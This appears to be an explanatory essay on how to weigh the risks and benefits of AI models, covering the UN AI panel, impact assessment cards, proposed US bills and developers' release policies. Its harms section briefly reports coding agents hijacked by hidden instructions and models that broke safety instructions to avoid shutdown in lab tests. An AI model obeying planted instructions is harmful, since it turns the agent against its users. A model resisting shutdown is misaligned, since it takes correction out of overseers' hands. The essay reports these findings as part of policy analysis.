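People use the same general-purpose model to write software, cheat in exams, plan meals and ask about a lump in the breast. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, although nobody has approved the chatbots for diagnosis. The panel considers AI built for one task easier to govern where the stakes are high, because such systems fit existing rules.

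Researchers can test one use at a time. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the exercises than those without one, and students whose version gave guided hints did 127 percent better. On a later test of what they had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. The same model could help or hinder learning depending on how its designers set it up, and reviewers who looked only at exercise scores would have missed the harm from the ordinary chatbot.

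AI systems have far too many uses to test each one in a trial, and developers replace their models every few months, sooner than most trials could finish. A reviewer could test the ten most common uses and estimate the risks and benefits of the rest, but the most dangerous uses are likely to be among the rare ones.

The people harmed by a model may also never have used it. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam does not benefit from the scammer's access to the model. Women could decline to take part in the breast-screening trial, but people cannot opt out of the risks created by others' use of a powerful model.

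Suppose a new model gives a billion people $100 of value each per year, or $100 billion in total, but also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, a tenth of the benefit. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion a year, equal to the benefit. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a disaster that has never happened, so the result of the review depends on the least reliable number in the calculation.

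A limit on individual risk could allow an AI model that might cause a disaster. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of killing a million people would expose each of the world's 8 billion people to a risk of about 1 in 8 million a year, well below the level at which British safety regulators stop asking for improvements. But the same regulators also have a guideline for single accidents, which treats a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 people as intolerable, and the model would far exceed that limit. For AI, a limit on the size and likelihood of one disaster seems more useful than a limit on each person's share of the risk.

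### Two international reviews

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN panel to bring together existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" in a yearly report. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel may not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI.

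The Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reports. The US government objected that the selection had not been transparent and that authoritarian governments might influence such a body. The Assembly still appointed the members in February 2026.

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By a strict definition, those four are not independent of the developers, though they know how the systems work and can't outvote the other 36. The panel's dependence on other people's data is a larger problem. The panel points out that the companies under test design most of the safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share.

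The panel first met on March 3, 2026 and published its preliminary report on July 1. If it took six or seven years, as the UN's climate panel does for each cycle of reports, its report would describe AI models that were no longer in use.

The panel found the firmest evidence of benefits for AI built for a particular task. Over 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes and, together with clinics that could treat them, has saved the sight of thousands. Autonomous laboratories have collected data on new materials more than ten times as fast.

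The evidence on AI's effects across the whole economy is much weaker. Forecasts of its effect on productivity range from less than 1 percent over ten years to scenarios in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to other jobs. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay.

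The harms the panel describes also range from well-documented to uncertain. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides. In one set of tests, attackers got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. Some models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The panel says nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and it can't yet say how much AI raises the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic.

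The panel doesn't weigh the benefits and risks against each other or say whether AI does more good than harm. That seems right, because it can't estimate the largest benefits or risks. Although the panel had to consider opportunities too, its central warning, on the page that introduces the *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the journalist Maria Ressa, one of the two co-chairs, as saying that on the present course "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises".

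The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also leads the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which more than 100 experts review the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments asked for it after a 2023 summit in Britain. The UN panel cites it repeatedly on risks, so the two reports are not independent checks on each other. The UN panel also covers benefits and narrow systems, and pays more attention to poor countries. The safety report leaves out most of AI's benefits but can go deeper into subjects such as biological weapons and loss of control. Leaving out benefits does less harm in such a report than in a law, because the report keeps no product off the market and ministers can learn about the benefits elsewhere.

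### Putting risks and benefits on one card

Few people will read a long report on an AI system, such as a supermarket's facial recognition, before forming an opinion of it. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page summary instead, designed using suggestions from three focus groups with 12 people in total. The top of the card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the AI Act. The middle lists the benefits, then the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Grids show which groups each benefit or risk affects: the organisation that uses the system, the people it is used on, or others such as institutions and the environment. The bottom explains how to complain.

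The researchers tested the card online with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the American population by age, sex and race. Each person did the same task twice, once with a card and once with a full report. They read about an invented supermarket system, either a face-recognition checkout or a car-park camera that reads number plates, and wrote an email for or against it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

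| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, and 70 percent of the public preferred it. Some participants found that it had too little detail for a hard decision.

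The scores measure how well people argued, not whether they decided correctly, which nobody could have checked for an invented system. The rubric gave credit for covering topics such as risks and precautions, which the card sets out under headings, so part of the improvement may only show that people could copy from the card more easily. The researchers also scored their own invention, though blind scoring reduces that problem.

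If a company lists "shorter queues" as a benefit on a card and no one checks the claim, a clear layout makes it more persuasive but no more accurate. The layout is also slightly uneven, because the risk level appears in colour at the top and comes from a law, while the benefits have no rating. An independent reviewer could fix both problems by adding an estimate of the benefit and saying how good the evidence for it is.

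### The American bills

The United States has no general law on releasing AI models, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). As described there, the proposals would judge a model by its danger alone, without weighing that danger against the model's benefits.

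The definition of danger might still allow benefits to be considered. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or help cause mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. The governor vetoed it. Congress also used the word "unreasonable" in the chemicals law, and companies and regulators have spent decades disputing what it allows. If legislators want the new bills to leave benefits out, they would do better to name a level of risk. If they want benefits counted, they should say who estimates them, because otherwise the developer will.

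Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator that looks only at danger would have no duty to consider patients whose doctors would have used a model it refused to approve. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its power to block models.

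The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, takes a partly different approach. Among other things, it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A developer that expects to pay for harm to non-users has a reason to weigh that harm against its profits, and no official has to put a figure on the benefits. This works for moderate harms, but liability would be weakest against the disasters that worry the bill's supporters most, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, the expected harm to the world is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million.

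### How developers decide what to release

In most countries, developers currently write the main test for their own new models. The UN panel notes that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, but that no outsider sets the thresholds or checks the results.

AI companies' published tests for releasing models mostly leave out benefits. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to releasing a model with "High" ability in areas such as biology only if safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The model's usefulness was not part of that test. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta wrote that it would consider benefits along with risks when deciding how to release a model, but would not release one that it rated above a certain level of risk. This resembles New Zealand's rule for modified organisms,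 under which benefits count only once an organism has met the minimum standards.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that one more model adds little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and the total risk can grow through a series of releases that each look harmless by comparison. The developer itself also judges how much help the rival's model gives.

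A company can release a model in stages rather than all at once or not at all. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. It published progressively larger versions and released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits from those repairs, including people who have never used the model. The same skill would let a criminal break into computers that nobody had repaired yet.

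Suppose an AI model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets the model on the same day, all 1,000 flaws are still unrepaired when attackers start looking. If vetted defenders get it three months earlier and repair 900, attackers can find only the remaining 100. The public gets nearly all the benefit with about a tenth of the exposure. In practice the gain would be smaller, because hospitals and small firms often take months to install repairs.

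Anthropic has since made the arrangement permanent in a different form. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory can therefore seek help that the company would refuse to the general public. The benefits of a dangerous skill thus affect who gets access to it, even if they don't affect how dangerous it is judged to be.

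The company still chooses whom to trust, and its customers are among the applicants. Large companies can apply more easily than a small bank in Nairobi, although criminals will attack both. The UN panel links the restricted releases to an uneven spread of AI's abilities across the world economy. Vetting also doesn't stop a model from disobeying a trustworthy user. An independent body could at least set the criteria and hear appeals from applicants the company rejects.

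Restricting access to an AI model also works only until a less careful developer offers a comparable one without restrictions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't take it back.
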